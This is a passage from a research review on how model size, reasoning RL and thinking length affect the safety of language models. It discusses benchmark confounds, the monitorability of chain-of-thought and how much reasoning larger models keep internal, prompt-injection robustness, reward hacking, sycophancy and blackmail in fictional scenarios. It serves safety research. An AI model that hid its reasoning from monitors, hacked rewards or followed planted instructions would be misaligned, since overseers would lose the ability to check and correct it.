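
In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI replaced 5% of a normal RL mixture with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, caution and openness to correction. They compared the resulting model with one that had the same amount of RL on the normal mixture alone. The new model did better on 44 of 53 independent safety and benefit tests, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 points higher. It did worse on three tests by a statistically significant margin.

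A version that used only health conversations for the 5% also improved on tests unrelated to health, including tests of reward hacking in code. Both models in each comparison were trained with RL, so the results isolate the effect of the added reward. They don't show whether the normal mixture had weakened safety.

RL can also repair some of the damage from imitation. *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) trained a distilled 7B model on a set of safety prompts, once by imitation and once by RL with a safety reward. Both versions became safer. Accuracy on AIME stayed roughly the same with imitation and improved slightly with RL. This is much better than the safety tax at 32B, although the examples differed as well as the method. Imitation was also less reliable across models. The same safety examples raised the distilled model's score on another test by 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1, but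 raised the score of IBM's Granite 4.0 Tiny by only 0.02.

Even a small model can do well on safety if it is trained with a suitable reward. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to reason about whether a request is safe. After a short imitation stage, they used GRPO with a safety reward on harmful prompts and a helpfulness reward on harmless ones. The model balanced safety against over-refusal better than some 8B Llama models, including some with specialised defences against jailbreaks.

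The harmless prompts were essential. In early runs with only harmful prompts, the reward quickly reached its maximum, the responses became short, and the model began to refuse harmless requests too.

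## Whether general capability explains the differences

Reasoning RL and extra parameters both make models better at many tasks, so they may affect safety for the same reason. On this view, a model's safety depends mainly on how capable it is, whether the capability came from size or from training. If RL made a 7B model as capable as a 14B model without RL, the two should be about equally safe.

### One score for general capability

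Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, developed a widely used way of testing how far safety scores depend on capability. Their title is a name for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. They took 26 finished chat models and their scores on 12 ability tests, which included school maths, medical questions and common sense. They rescaled every test to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Principal component analysis then gave them the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varied most between models:

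capability of model i = w1·z(i,1) + w2·z(i,2) + … + w12·z(i,12)

Here z(i,j) is the rescaled score of model i on test j, and the weights w are the same for every model. A model that does well on nearly all the tests gets a high total. Llama 3 70B, for example, scored 4.58, while Qwen1.5 0.5B scored −7.56. This total accounted for 70.8% of the variation in scores on the 12 tests.

Ren and colleagues then calculated the rank correlation between capability and each safety benchmark, scoring every benchmark so that higher meant safer. The table shows some of their results.

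| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | +82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | +81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | +79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | +33% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists jailbreak prompts written by people | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Does not repeat the user's opinion | −67% |
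| WMDP biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Around half of the benchmarks largely tracked capability, so a developer could improve those scores just by training a larger model. The results for jailbreaks and sycophancy matter more for ladder experiments. More capable models were clearly more sycophantic. They may also have resisted jailbreaks less well, but with 26 models, a correlation weaker than about 39% could easily be due to chance.

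These correlations come from finished models, so they can't show whether capability causes the differences. Pretraining compute had almost the same correlations with ETHICS and sycophancy as capability did.

### What later studies found

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) collected results for 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour often had more in common with ability tests than with other benchmarks of the same kind. In one bias question, the model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym, then asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, and a model can miss it through prejudice or just poor reasoning.

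Refusal was an exception. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Scores on OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, were much more closely related to scores on other over-refusal tests than to scores on tests of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension. Ladder experiments commonly measure harmful compliance and over-refusal, and general capability seems unlikely to explain either fully.

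Desai and colleagues also found that how similarly two benchmarks ranked models depended more on how they were scored than on what they tested. Benchmarks that used a language model as judge tended to rank models similarly, even when they tested different things. Some of the correlation between a capability test and a safety test may therefore come from being scored the same way.

#### Predicting the harm that RL causes

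A safety benchmark would be more useful if it could predict how a model will change during RL. Eshuijs and colleagues tested this on 11 chat models from *Safetywashing*, reusing the published scores. They correlated each benchmark's scores with the harmful-exploitation gaps that the models developed in three chatbot environments. A good predictor of safety would have a negative correlation, because safer models should develop smaller gaps.

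| Score before RL | Therapy Talk | Action Advice | Political Question-Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability | −0.63 | +0.90 | +0.76 |
| Sycophancy | +0.31 | −0.87 | −0.57 |
| Discrim-Eval | −0.64 | +0.57 | +0.65 |
| Jailbreaks | −0.09 | +0.07 | +0.21 |

Scores on most of the seven safety benchmarks did not predict the gap. Resistance to jailbreaks had almost no relation to it in any environment, and the four benchmarks not shown were no better as predictors. Discrim-Eval had statistically significant correlations with the gap in two environments, but in opposite directions.

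Eshuijs and colleagues count sycophancy as the exception because it predicted the gap well in Action Advice, where the model had to work out what the user wanted to hear. But capability predicted that gap at least as well. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models are more sycophantic, so the sycophancy score may partly reflect capability.

Capability was the most consistent predictor in the table, but its direction, like that of the size effect, changed with the environment. General capability may therefore determine how well a model learns what an environment rewards, but it doesn't determine whether what it learns is harmful.

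### Xin's test of written reasoning

The strongest support for the capability view comes from tests of a narrower question, whether a model's answer depends on the reasoning steps it writes down. If it doesn't, people who monitor the reasoning for signs of trouble will learn little from it. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, tested this on 25 open models, including ten Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 14B, eight OLMo 2 checkpoints, and models from the Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families.

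Each problem started with the letters A to D in four boxes and listed between 2 and 24 swaps. The model had to write out the contents of all four boxes after every swap. Xin then replaced one written state with a different valid arrangement and had the model continue from there.

Suppose the boxes hold A, B, C, D. Swapping boxes 1 and 2 gives B, A, C, D, and then swapping boxes 2 and 3 gives B, C, A, D. If Xin changes the state after the first swap to D, A, C, B, a model that relies on its written steps will finish with D, C, A, B. The rules determine every state, so Xin could check exactly whether the answer followed from the altered state.

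Among the Qwen3 models, the answer followed the altered step 16% to 18% of the time at 0.6B and 97% to 100% at 14B. Across all 25 models, this rate had a correlation of 0.99 with step accuracy, the share of problems on which the model's own steps were correct up to the alteration. The OLMo 2 checkpoints could barely do the task, but without them the published figures still give a correlation of 0.98 for the 16 models from the other three families, not counting an extra compressed copy of Qwen3-4B.

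Models with similar step accuracy behaved similarly despite differences in size. Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 3 4B had step accuracies of 93% and 94%, and both followed the alteration 85% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B was larger but had a lower step accuracy of 85%, and it followed the alteration 73% of the time.

#### Whether size matters beyond accuracy

Part of this correlation is built into the task, because a model that can't carry out swaps can't carry an altered state forward either. Xin therefore repeated the analysis using only problems on which the model's own steps had been correct up to that point. Among the 12 models with a step accuracy of at least 50%, the rate still rose with size (rank correlation 0.80). Xin concludes that size matters even when correctness is held fixed.

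That conclusion is doubtful because a model may have up to 23 swaps left after the alteration, and getting the earlier steps right doesn't guarantee that it can do the rest. When the more capable models failed to follow an alteration, they mostly reached some other wrong arrangement. No model returned to the correct arrangement more than 6% of the time. More than half of the answers from Llama 3.2 3B were unreadable. The smaller models were probably making mistakes rather than ignoring what they had written, so the remaining effect of size could still be due to capability.

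#### Base and post-trained models

Xin also compared base Qwen3 models with the finished versions. The last two columns include only problems where the model's earlier steps were correct.

| Size | Step accuracy, base | Step accuracy, finished | Followed alteration, base | Followed alteration, finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 21.6% | 22.5% | 38.9% | 43.5% |
| 1.7B | 53.3% | 93.4% | 58.3% | 86.1% |
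| 4B | 96.6% | 96.2% | 93.4% | 91.2% |
| 8B | 97.9% | 88.8% | 93.4% | 94.1% |
| 14B | 99.8% | 99.9% | 97.3% | 99.6% |

At 4B and above, the two versions differed by less than 3 percentage points. The only large difference was at 1.7B, where the finished model was also much more accurate. The capability view predicts this pattern, although models that already follow the alteration more than 90% of the time have little room to improve.

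The comparison provides little evidence about reasoning RL. Xin switched off Qwen3's thinking mode, so it did not test long reasoning. The Qwen team had also trained the finished models at these five sizes mainly by distillation.

The result may also depend on the task. Without written steps, even the largest models did no better than chance on problems with four or more swaps. With only two swaps, the finished 14B model solved 58% of problems without written steps, compared with 9% for the 0.6B model. A model that can do a task without written steps has less need to rely on them. Xin suggests this is why earlier studies, which used easier or more familiar tasks, often found that larger models relied less on their reasoning.

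### Three ways to control for capability

Researchers can include capability in a regression, compare models with equal capability, or use only tasks that the models can solve.

#### Capability in a regression

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, used rank-based regression on up to 22 models. They measured capability with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and GPQA, a set of hard science questions. To compare two safety tests, they ranked the models on both tests and on capability, removed the part of each safety ranking that capability predicted, and correlated what was left.

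After this adjustment, scores on AgentHarm, which tests whether a model will carry out harmful tasks with software tools, still correlated at 0.72 with jailbreak resistance. Both tests measure harmful compliance, and their scores evidently reflect something that MMLU and GPQA don't measure.

The method can only remove the effect of the capability it measures. Knowledge tests may miss skill with tools, for example, and random error in the scores also keeps the method from removing the full effect. The choice of models matters too. Among 21 models, the more capable ones were more likely to resort to blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 between capability and safety. Among 40 models the correlation was only −0.16, although the difference could be due to chance.

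Small samples are a particular problem for ladders of model sizes, since even the full Qwen2.5 ladder has only seven. Wang and colleagues first saw a strong trade-off between two safety tests in seven models (a correlation of −0.64), but it vanished with 18 models (+0.02). When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

#### Matched models

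Matching models on capability requires no assumption about the shape of the relationship between capability and safety, but suitable pairs can be hard to find. Wang and colleagues report results for a good pair, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, which come from the same developer, have the same number of parameters and scored 46.7% and 50.0% on GPQA. On AgentHarm's harmful tasks, the older model met 22% of the grading criteria and the newer one met 61%. Size and capability as measured by GPQA can hardly explain that difference.

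#### Solvable tasks

Testing a model only on tasks it can solve prevents incompetence from being mistaken for safety or unreliability. Xin did this by keeping only problems whose earlier steps were correct. This is difficult because training changes which tasks a model can solve.

Suppose a model gets the steps right on 40 easy problems before RL and follows the alteration on 36 of them, or 90%. After RL, its results on those 40 are the same, but it also gets the steps right on 40 harder problems and follows the alteration on 20 of them. Its overall rate falls to 56 out of 80, or 70%. The model appears to rely less on its written steps, although its behavior on the easy problems hasn't changed.

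Economists face the same problem when they study how education affects wages using only people who have jobs. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) warns that this can bias the result, because education affects who has a job. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), such a comparison generally has no causal meaning unless the treatment does not change the characteristic used to select people.

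Researchers studying models have a solution that studies of people lack, because they can give a model the same problem before and after training. If they keep only the problems that both versions solve, the example gives 90% both before and after training. The result applies only to the easier problems, and researchers should generate several answers to each problem so that lucky successes don't determine which ones they keep.

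### Capability as part of the effect of RL

All three methods have a deeper problem when they use capability measured after RL. Training raises capability, which may in turn affect safety, so capability may be a mediator. Holding it constant would then remove the part of RL's effect on safety that passes through it.

The total effect of RL is the whole change in safety that it causes. The direct effect is the part that does not pass through capability. In the simplest case, where the effects add up,

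total effect = direct effect + (gain in capability × effect of each point of capability)

Suppose RL directly raises harmful compliance by 8 percentage points and also raises capability by 10 points, and each point of capability lowers harmful compliance by half a percentage point. The total effect is 8 − 5 = +3 percentage points. A regression that holds capability constant would give +8, which overstates the increase in harmful compliance a developer would see. If each point of capability instead raised harmful compliance by half a percentage point, the total effect would be +13, and the same regression would still give +8, which understates it.

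*Not always towards the null* (Smit, Boroumand and colleagues, 2026) shows that mistakenly adjusting for a mediator can make an effect look larger, although researchers often expect it only to make effects look smaller. In a simulation of education's effect on breast cancer, with smoking as the mediator, more education raised the risk by 2 percentage points overall. Holding smoking constant increased the estimate to 13 points because it removed the benefit that educated women got from smoking less.

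Adjusting for a proxy for capability, such as a maths score after RL, has the same problem as adjusting for capability itself. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2019) shows that adjusting for a consequence of a mediator partly blocks the effect that runs through that mediator, which here is capability.

Adjusting for capability can also introduce a new bias if something else affects both capability and safety, as better pretraining data might. If a model with RL and a model without it are equally capable, the one without RL probably had better data. That data may also make it safer, which would make RL look more harmful than it is.

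Adjusting for capability measured before RL doesn't remove any of the effect of RL, because training can't change a score that already exists. It would remove part of the effect of size, because extra parameters improve a model during pretraining, which makes this capability a mediator.

Smit and colleagues point out that adjusting for a variable can change an odds ratio even when that variable is neither a mediator nor a source of bias. Estimates of total and direct effects are therefore easier to compare in percentage points than in log-odds.

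A developer deciding whether to run RL needs to know the total effect, because users will get the model with all its new abilities. Estimating the direct effect tests the capability view, which implies that this effect should be close to zero.

### Equal capability at different sizes

Before RL, the larger models in a family are usually more capable, so a regression can hardly separate the effect of capability from that of size. RL makes capability less closely tied to size. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained base Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on about 8,000 maths problems per run, using the same hyperparameters throughout. The table shows average accuracy on six maths benchmarks.

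| Size | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 12.1% | 20.9% |
| 1.5B | 18.5% | 36.1% |
| 7B | 40.3% | 55.2% |
| 14B | 43.2% | 56.8% |
| 32B | 45.9% | 61.9% |

After RL, the 7B model was better at maths than the 32B model was before RL. Among the three largest models, size and accuracy have a rank correlation of 1 before RL, but this falls to 0.48 when the trained versions are included. The 7B model's accuracy rose from 40.3% to 55.2% during RL, so it must have passed close to 43.2%, the 14B model's score before RL. An experimenter who saved the 7B model often enough during RL could compare the two at equal accuracy.

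Here is how that comparison could work for a pair of instruct models, with invented numbers.

| Model | Capability | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 7B before RL | 40 | 14% |
| 7B after RL | 50 | 18% |
| 14B before RL | 50 | 10% |
| 14B after RL | 60 | 14% |

The 7B model after RL and the 14B model before RL are equally capable, but their rates of harmful compliance differ by 8 points. If capability alone determined safety, the rates would be the same. Harmful compliance rises by 4 points with a 10-point capability gain from RL, but falls by 4 points with the same gain from size.

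The four results can't show how much capability contributes. If 10 points of capability lower harmful compliance by 2 points, then RL directly adds 6 and the larger size directly removes 2. If 10 points of capability instead raise harmful compliance by 2 points, then RL directly adds 2 and the larger size directly removes 6. Both explanations fit the table exactly. Testing more prompts would not help, because capability in this example is the sum of a gain from size and a gain from training.

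Cho and colleagues' real results show a similar pattern. The larger model gave fewer harmful answers, but maths RL increased harmful answers at both sizes, although the increase was clear only at 32B. This pattern counts against a simple capability explanation, but the test was weak because RL improved reasoning only modestly.

Models matched on maths may also differ in other abilities, because the gains in the experiment by Tan and colleagues barely extended beyond maths. A 7B model could therefore equal a 14B model at maths while knowing less and following instructions less reliably. The capability score from *Safetywashing* covers more subjects, but its weights come from differences between finished models, whose abilities mostly rise together. Maths RL mainly raises maths ability, so two models could have the same total score but quite different strengths. Experimenters should report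 the separate test scores as well as the total.

To separate the effect of capability from the effects of size and RL, developers need another way to change capability. They could pretrain models of the same size on different amounts of text, but this takes a lot of compute. Letting one model think for longer takes less compute and can raise its accuracy without changing its weights.

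## Small models that think long against large models that think briefly

A small model can often make up for its size by thinking longer. Anyone comparing its safety with that of a large model that answers quickly has to decide how much thinking each model gets. One common choice is matched compute, in which both models use the same number of arithmetic operations per answer.

### The cost of an answer

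To produce one token, a model uses each of its N parameters in one multiplication and one addition, so a token costs about 2N operations. The model also relates each new token to all the earlier ones, a step called attention, which takes more work as the text grows. In each layer (a processing stage that every token passes through), the token at position t adds about 4 × width × t operations, where width is the number of values that represent a token inside the model. Over an answer of T tokens, the total is

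operations = 2 × N × T + 2 × layers × width × T²

*Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) also divides the compute per token into a dense part and an attention part.

Suppose Qwen2.5-7B thinks for 8,000 tokens and Qwen2.5-32B for 1,750.

| | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 28 | 64 |
| Width | 3,584 | 5,120 |
| Tokens | 8,000 | 1,750 |
| Operations before attention | 1.12 × 10^14 | 1.12 × 10^14 |
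| Added by attention | 11.5% | 1.8% |

The layer counts come from the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) and the widths from the *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024), which covers programming models with the same architecture. The dimensions in *Reviser* (2026) give 7.07 billion and 31.98 billion weights that take part in multiplications, so the rounded parameter counts are accurate enough for this purpose.

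Including attention raises the compute for the 7B model's answer by about 10%, and the 32B model would use the same amount at about 1,910 tokens. The increase grows with the length of the answer. At about 70,000 tokens, attention would double the 7B model's compute.

### The cost of training

Pretraining takes about 6ND operations for a model with N parameters and D tokens of text. Each token takes 2N operations to process and about 4N more to work out how to adjust the weights. The Qwen team reports 18 trillion tokens of pretraining data for Qwen2.5. If both sizes trained on all of it, pretraining took about 7.6 × 10^23 operations for the 7B model and 3.5 × 10^24 for the 32B.

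In RL, the model uses 2N operations to generate each token and 6N to learn from it. A drift penalty adds a pass through the reference copy, which uses another 2N, for a total of 10N. With eight answers per problem, all at the 4,096-token maximum, a run by Tan and colleagues on their roughly 50,000 problems would process 1.6 billion tokens. Leaving attention aside, that takes 0.015% as much compute as pretraining. The share is the same for every model size because both amounts of compute are proportional to N. Even with 64 answers per problem, it would be only 0.12%.

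Processor time leads to a similar conclusion. Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026) used about 120 GPU-hours to train a 7B model with RL in *When2Think*. Their GPUs can each perform at most about 10^15 operations per second, so the run used less than 0.06% of the compute we estimate for pretraining Qwen2.5-7B. But Khatri and colleagues used more than 800 times as many GPU-hours to train their 8B model with RL.

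Two answers with equal inference compute (the operations spent on generating them) can therefore come from models with very different total compute. In the example, the 32B model needed 4.6 times as much pretraining. One way to include this is to spread the training cost over all the queries that a model will ever answer:

total per query = inference compute + training compute / number of queries

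With training included, each answer from the 32B model would cost about four times as much as one from the 7B over a billion queries like the one in the example. Over a trillion queries, the difference would shrink to about 2%. The training cost matters to a developer choosing which model to build, but not to someone who downloads finished weights, because the developer has already paid it.

### Equal compute, time, price and accuracy

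Two models that use equal compute can take different amounts of time to answer. A model has to write its tokens one after another, but the server can divide the work on each token among several processors. Suppose the server splits the 32B model over four processors and runs the 7B model on one. If the time per token depends mainly on how many parameters each processor has to read from memory, the 7B model takes about four times as long to write its 8,000 tokens as the 32B model takes to write its 1,750.

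Models can also be compared by price. *OckBench* (Du, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 combinations of model and reasoning effort on 200 maths, coding and science problems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 82.5% and GPT-5.4 scored 82.0%. The DeepSeek model wrote 26 times as many tokens, but its answers cost $4.70 in total, compared with $9.50 for GPT-5.4. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was slightly less accurate than GPT-5.4 and cost $12.60, despite a much lower price per token. Prices also reflect what providers choose to charge, so they are a poor guide to the number of operations.

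Comparing models at equal accuracy is one way to control for capability. It suits a developer who wants the safest model that reaches a certain level of performance, but the models may use different amounts of compute. If a small model needs much more thinking to match a large model's accuracy, it could be safer than the large model at equal accuracy but less safe at equal compute.

### Small models often write more

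A small model with no limit on how long it thinks may not save any compute. Du and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-9B solved 21.5% of their problems, while the largest Qwen3.5 model solved 67.5%. The larger model has 397 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion for each token. It wrote about 26,000 tokens per problem, and the 9B model wrote 4.4 times as many. Excluding attention, the 9B model therefore used about 2.3 times as many operations.

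The benchmark probably exaggerates the usual gap, because Du and colleagues chose the problems on which the models' response lengths differed most. They also had every model always pick its most probable next token, which can cause a model to get stuck repeating itself.

Shim and colleagues describe the same pattern in Olmo 3, the open model family that both Latif and colleagues and Golechha and colleagues used in their safety tests. On GSM-Plus, a set of altered school maths problems, the 7B models wrote more tokens than the 32B models and were much less accurate. At each size, the versions trained with RL wrote more than those with only supervised fine-tuning and were modestly more accurate. Shim and colleagues attribute the extra length to a reward that doesn't depend on length and to the lack of a drift penalty.

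However, the evidence needs checking because the caption of their graph gives the sizes as 1.5B and 7B. The model version also matters. The developers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025), describes a later 32B release, Olmo 3.1 Think, that was trained on more passes through the RL data. Comparing it with the original 7B model would mix the effect of size with the effect of more RL.

Small models may write more partly because they fail more often. Many of the wrong answers from the 1.5B model that Shim and colleagues trained were very long, and some reached the length limit. A large model might write just as much on problems that were equally hard for it. Even when a small model writes longer answers, it can still use less compute than a larger one. On AIME 2024, the distilled R1 1.5B model wrote about twice as many tokens as the 7B version but used fewer operations.

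### How much the reasoning reveals

Longer reasoning may also help safety, because it gives a person or a monitoring program more to read. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict properties of a model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated or relied on a hint. It presents 13 evaluations covering 24 environments.

Some of these evaluations change the model's situation and test whether the monitor can identify from the reasoning why the behaviour changed. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions and test whether the monitor can identify which one the model used. The rest test whether the monitor can predict a measurable property of the result, such as reward hacking.

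#### The metric

The score is called g-mean²:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is how often the monitor flags a case when the behaviour is present. The true negative rate is how often it leaves a case unflagged when the behaviour is absent.

Suppose a model cheats in 20 of 1,000 answers. A monitor that never flags anything is right 98% of the time, but its true positive rate is zero, so its score (the true positive rate times the true negative rate) is also zero. A monitor that catches 16 of the 20 and correctly clears 931 of the other 980 is right only 94.7% of the time, but it scores 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. Flagging answers by coin toss would score 0.25.

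If another model cheated in half its answers and the monitor had the same two rates, the score would still be 0.76. This makes the metric useful for comparing models of different sizes, where both size and RL can change how often a model cheats. The score is still imprecise when cheating is rare. With only 20 cases of cheating, a true positive rate of 80% has a standard error of about nine percentage points.

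*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two other measures, legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning the answer required. Neither measure requires examples of misbehaviour, but a model could score well on both and still write reasoning that differs from what produced the answer.

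#### The comparison of model sizes

OpenAI pretrained a family of models using amounts of compute that spanned a hundredfold range, making the networks deeper and wider as compute increased. It then trained each model with RL on the same maths, science and coding tasks, and tested it at many levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks.

OpenAI compared the models' monitorability at equal capability, interpolating linearly between the effort levels it had measured. It defined capability as the average pass rate on GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), AIME 2025 and Codeforces (competitive programming).

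In general, a smaller model at higher effort could reach about the same capability as a larger model at low effort, and its reasoning gave the monitor more information. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper on this work at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, adds that the smaller model needs more inference compute to match the larger one.

The main comparison therefore matches models on capability rather than compute. OpenAI also illustrates how a developer could use the same extra compute either to have the large model think somewhat longer or to switch to a smaller model that writes many more tokens. The smaller model is slightly less capable but much easier to monitor. OpenAI calls this loss of capability a "monitorability tax", although it also uses the term for the extra compute needed to match the larger model's capability. The comparison doesn't account for waiting time.

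OpenAI had reason to expect this result. A larger model performs more operations per token, so more of its reasoning can take place inside the network without appearing in the text. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) provides some independent support. It used probes, small programs that predict a model's final answer from its internal activity, to compare distilled R1 models of several sizes on MMLU.

At the start of the reasoning, a probe could predict the answer more accurately in larger models. In smaller models, a monitor that read only the text came closer to matching the probe, particularly in the first half of the reasoning. The smaller models' written reasoning therefore reflected their internal processing better.

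OpenAI also found that models generally become easier to monitor as they think for longer. At equal capability, the smaller model has fewer parameters and produces more reasoning text, so either could explain why it is easier to monitor. Comparing models of different sizes at equal reasoning length would help separate the two effects.

Another OpenAI result suggests that a model can still produce some of the missing information later. When the researchers asked the model follow-up questions about a finished answer and let the monitor read the reasoning behind its replies, monitorability improved, especially at low reasoning effort. Follow-up questions might therefore cost a developer less than switching to a smaller model, since they are only needed for suspicious answers.

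The advantage of small models probably disappears below a certain size. When a step in its reasoning was altered, Xin's 0.6B model rarely changed its answer to match, and reasoning that doesn't determine the answer is of little use to a monitor. OpenAI also acknowledges that smaller models may use their reasoning less effectively.

OpenAI trained each model only once, and its "medium" model fell far from the trend. The capability tests also resembled the tasks used in RL, so models with equal scores may perform differently on other kinds of tasks.

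The evidence on RL itself comes from two of OpenAI's large training runs. Monitorability rose during the early steps and then changed little. OpenAI concludes that RL at its current scale doesn't seriously reduce monitorability, but doesn't rule out a decline with much more RL. Two runs can't show whether RL's effect depends on model size, and neither can the family of different-sized models if OpenAI compares them only after RL.

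### Thinking time and resistance to attacks

More thinking can also make a model harder to manipulate. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this on two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. On tasks with unambiguous rules, attacks generally succeeded less often when the models thought for longer. Extra thinking did not reliably protect the models against requests for help with wrongdoing, where even human judges often disagreed about what broke the rules. They also note that, without special training against attacks, larger pretraining runs had done little, if anything, to make models more robust.

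*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on 12 open reasoning models from 7B to 32B, with limits of 100 to 16,000 thinking tokens. Most models got better at ignoring instructions planted in a document, and at not revealing secrets contained in their prompts, when they thought for longer. QwQ-32B, for example, went from ignoring about 35% of planted instructions to ignoring about 75%.

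Refusal of harmful requests barely changed, and Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every limit. Latif and colleagues also found only a small effect when they switched thinking on in the same model. Thinking time may therefore matter less for harmful compliance, which ladder experiments often measure, than for other kinds of safety.

The results reversed when Wu and colleagues looked for unsafe text in the reasoning itself. On planted instructions, the score of a 14B distilled model fell from about 90% at the shortest limit to below 20% at the longest. Some decline is almost inevitable, because each extra token is another chance to write something unsafe. If every token carries an independent risk p, the chance of at least one unsafe token in T tokens is

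1 − (1 − p)^T

If each token carries a one in 10,000 risk of unsafe text, the chance that some appears is 16% over 1,750 tokens and 55% over 8,000. At matched compute, the 7B model in the earlier example would expose unsafe text far more often than the 32B, even if both were equally safe per token. Wu and colleagues caution that unsafe text in the reasoning doesn't always cause harm, since that depends on what the attacker wants. Hiding the reasoning from users, as many companies do, reduces this risk and still lets the company's own monitor read the reasoning.

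### Why thinking length is hard to control

An experimenter can choose a model's size and whether to give it RL, but thinking length normally depends on the model's training and on the problem. Shim and colleagues report lengths for DeepScaleR, a distilled 1.5B model given RL on maths. RL lengthened its answers to the easier problems in GSM-Plus, from 590 to 1,358 tokens per problem, but shortened its answers to the harder ones in AIME 2024, from 14,195 to 8,473. Without a fixed limit on thinking length, a comparison of a model before and after RL therefore also includes a change in that length, which can go in either direction.

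Sorting a model's answers by length doesn't show whether longer thinking helps, because harder questions tend to get longer answers. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) followed the same unfinished answers over time in reasoning models of 1.5B and 7B, and found that their accuracy rose by 8.5 points at 1.5B and 20.0 points at 7B. Average accuracy among the answers still in progress nevertheless fell beyond about 2,000 tokens, because the answers that had already finished were more often correct and the harder cases remained.

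The link between length and accuracy also varies between models. According to *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026), unusually long reasoning was a sign of failure in R1 and its distilled versions, but hardly at all in Qwen3-30B-Thinking. A length correction based on one model could therefore give misleading results on another.

It is better to impose the length, as with Qwen3's thinking budget. Wu and colleagues used a similar method called budget forcing, which also adds the word "Wait" to make a model continue when it would otherwise stop early. An effort setting like OpenAI's gives looser control, because the number of tokens still varies between problems.

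The same thinking limit can suit one model size better than another. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested Qwen reasoning models on questions about what characters in a story believe. On one benchmark, the 8B model did best with a limit of 1,000 tokens and the 32B model with 2,000, so larger models don't always need less thinking. Testing both at 1,000 tokens would have favoured the 8B model.

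A token limit that is too tight can make a larger model score below a smaller one. In *The Coupling Tax* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B with thinking on did worse than an 8B model at every limit tested. With a limit of 512 tokens, it solved only 18.4% of a set of school maths problems and reached a final answer within the limit on 0.7% of them. With thinking off, it solved 95.5%. A safety test with such a limit would mostly measure how a model behaves when interrupted. Experimenters should therefore try several limits and report how many tokens each model used and how often the limit cut off its reasoning.

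## Why small models can look safer than they are

A model can fail to help with a harmful request because it refuses or because its answer is useless. Many safety tests give both outcomes the same low score, so a small model that rarely writes a useful answer can look safe. Its score may also be so close to the minimum that real changes in its behaviour hardly affect it, which is known as a floor effect.

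### Willingness and competence

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, point out that a model gives useful harmful information only when it is both willing and able to. In the simplest case,

measured harm = willingness × competence

Willingness is the share of harmful requests that the model tries to answer. Competence is the average usefulness of those answers, scored from 0 to 1.

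Suppose reasoning RL raises willingness from 10% to 20% in a small model and a large one, and leaves their competence unchanged.

| | Willingness | Competence | Measured harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, before RL | 10% | 0.2 | 2% |
| Small, after RL | 20% | 0.2 | 4% |
| Large, before RL | 10% | 0.9 | 9% |
| Large, after RL | 20% | 0.9 | 18% |

Training made both models more willing to comply by the same amount, but measured harm rose by 2 points in the small model and 9 in the large one. This 7-point interaction between size and training comes entirely from competence. The small model's rise might also be statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the test had 313 prompts and marked each answer as harmful or not, the 2-point rise would be 1.5 standard errors from zero and the 9-point rise 3.3.

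RL can also raise measured harm without making a model more willing. If the small model's willingness stays at 10% but its competence doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, measured harm again goes from 2% to 4%. The model refuses as often as before, but the result looks like a loss of safety. The extra harm is real, since people who misuse the model get better help, but RL didn't weaken refusal, so more refusal training wouldn't address the cause.

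### How useful the unsafe answers are

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, measured both how often models gave unsafe answers and how harmful those answers were. They compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. They also compared R1-70b, a distilled version of R1, with Llama 3.3 70B, the model it started from.

The first test used AIR-Bench, a set of 5,694 prompts covering risks named in government regulations and company policies. For each pair of models, the test compared only answers to questions that both had answered unsafely, and two reward models rated how helpful those answers were. The reasoning models' answers scored higher, but they were also usually more detailed and better structured, so the ratings may partly reflect presentation.

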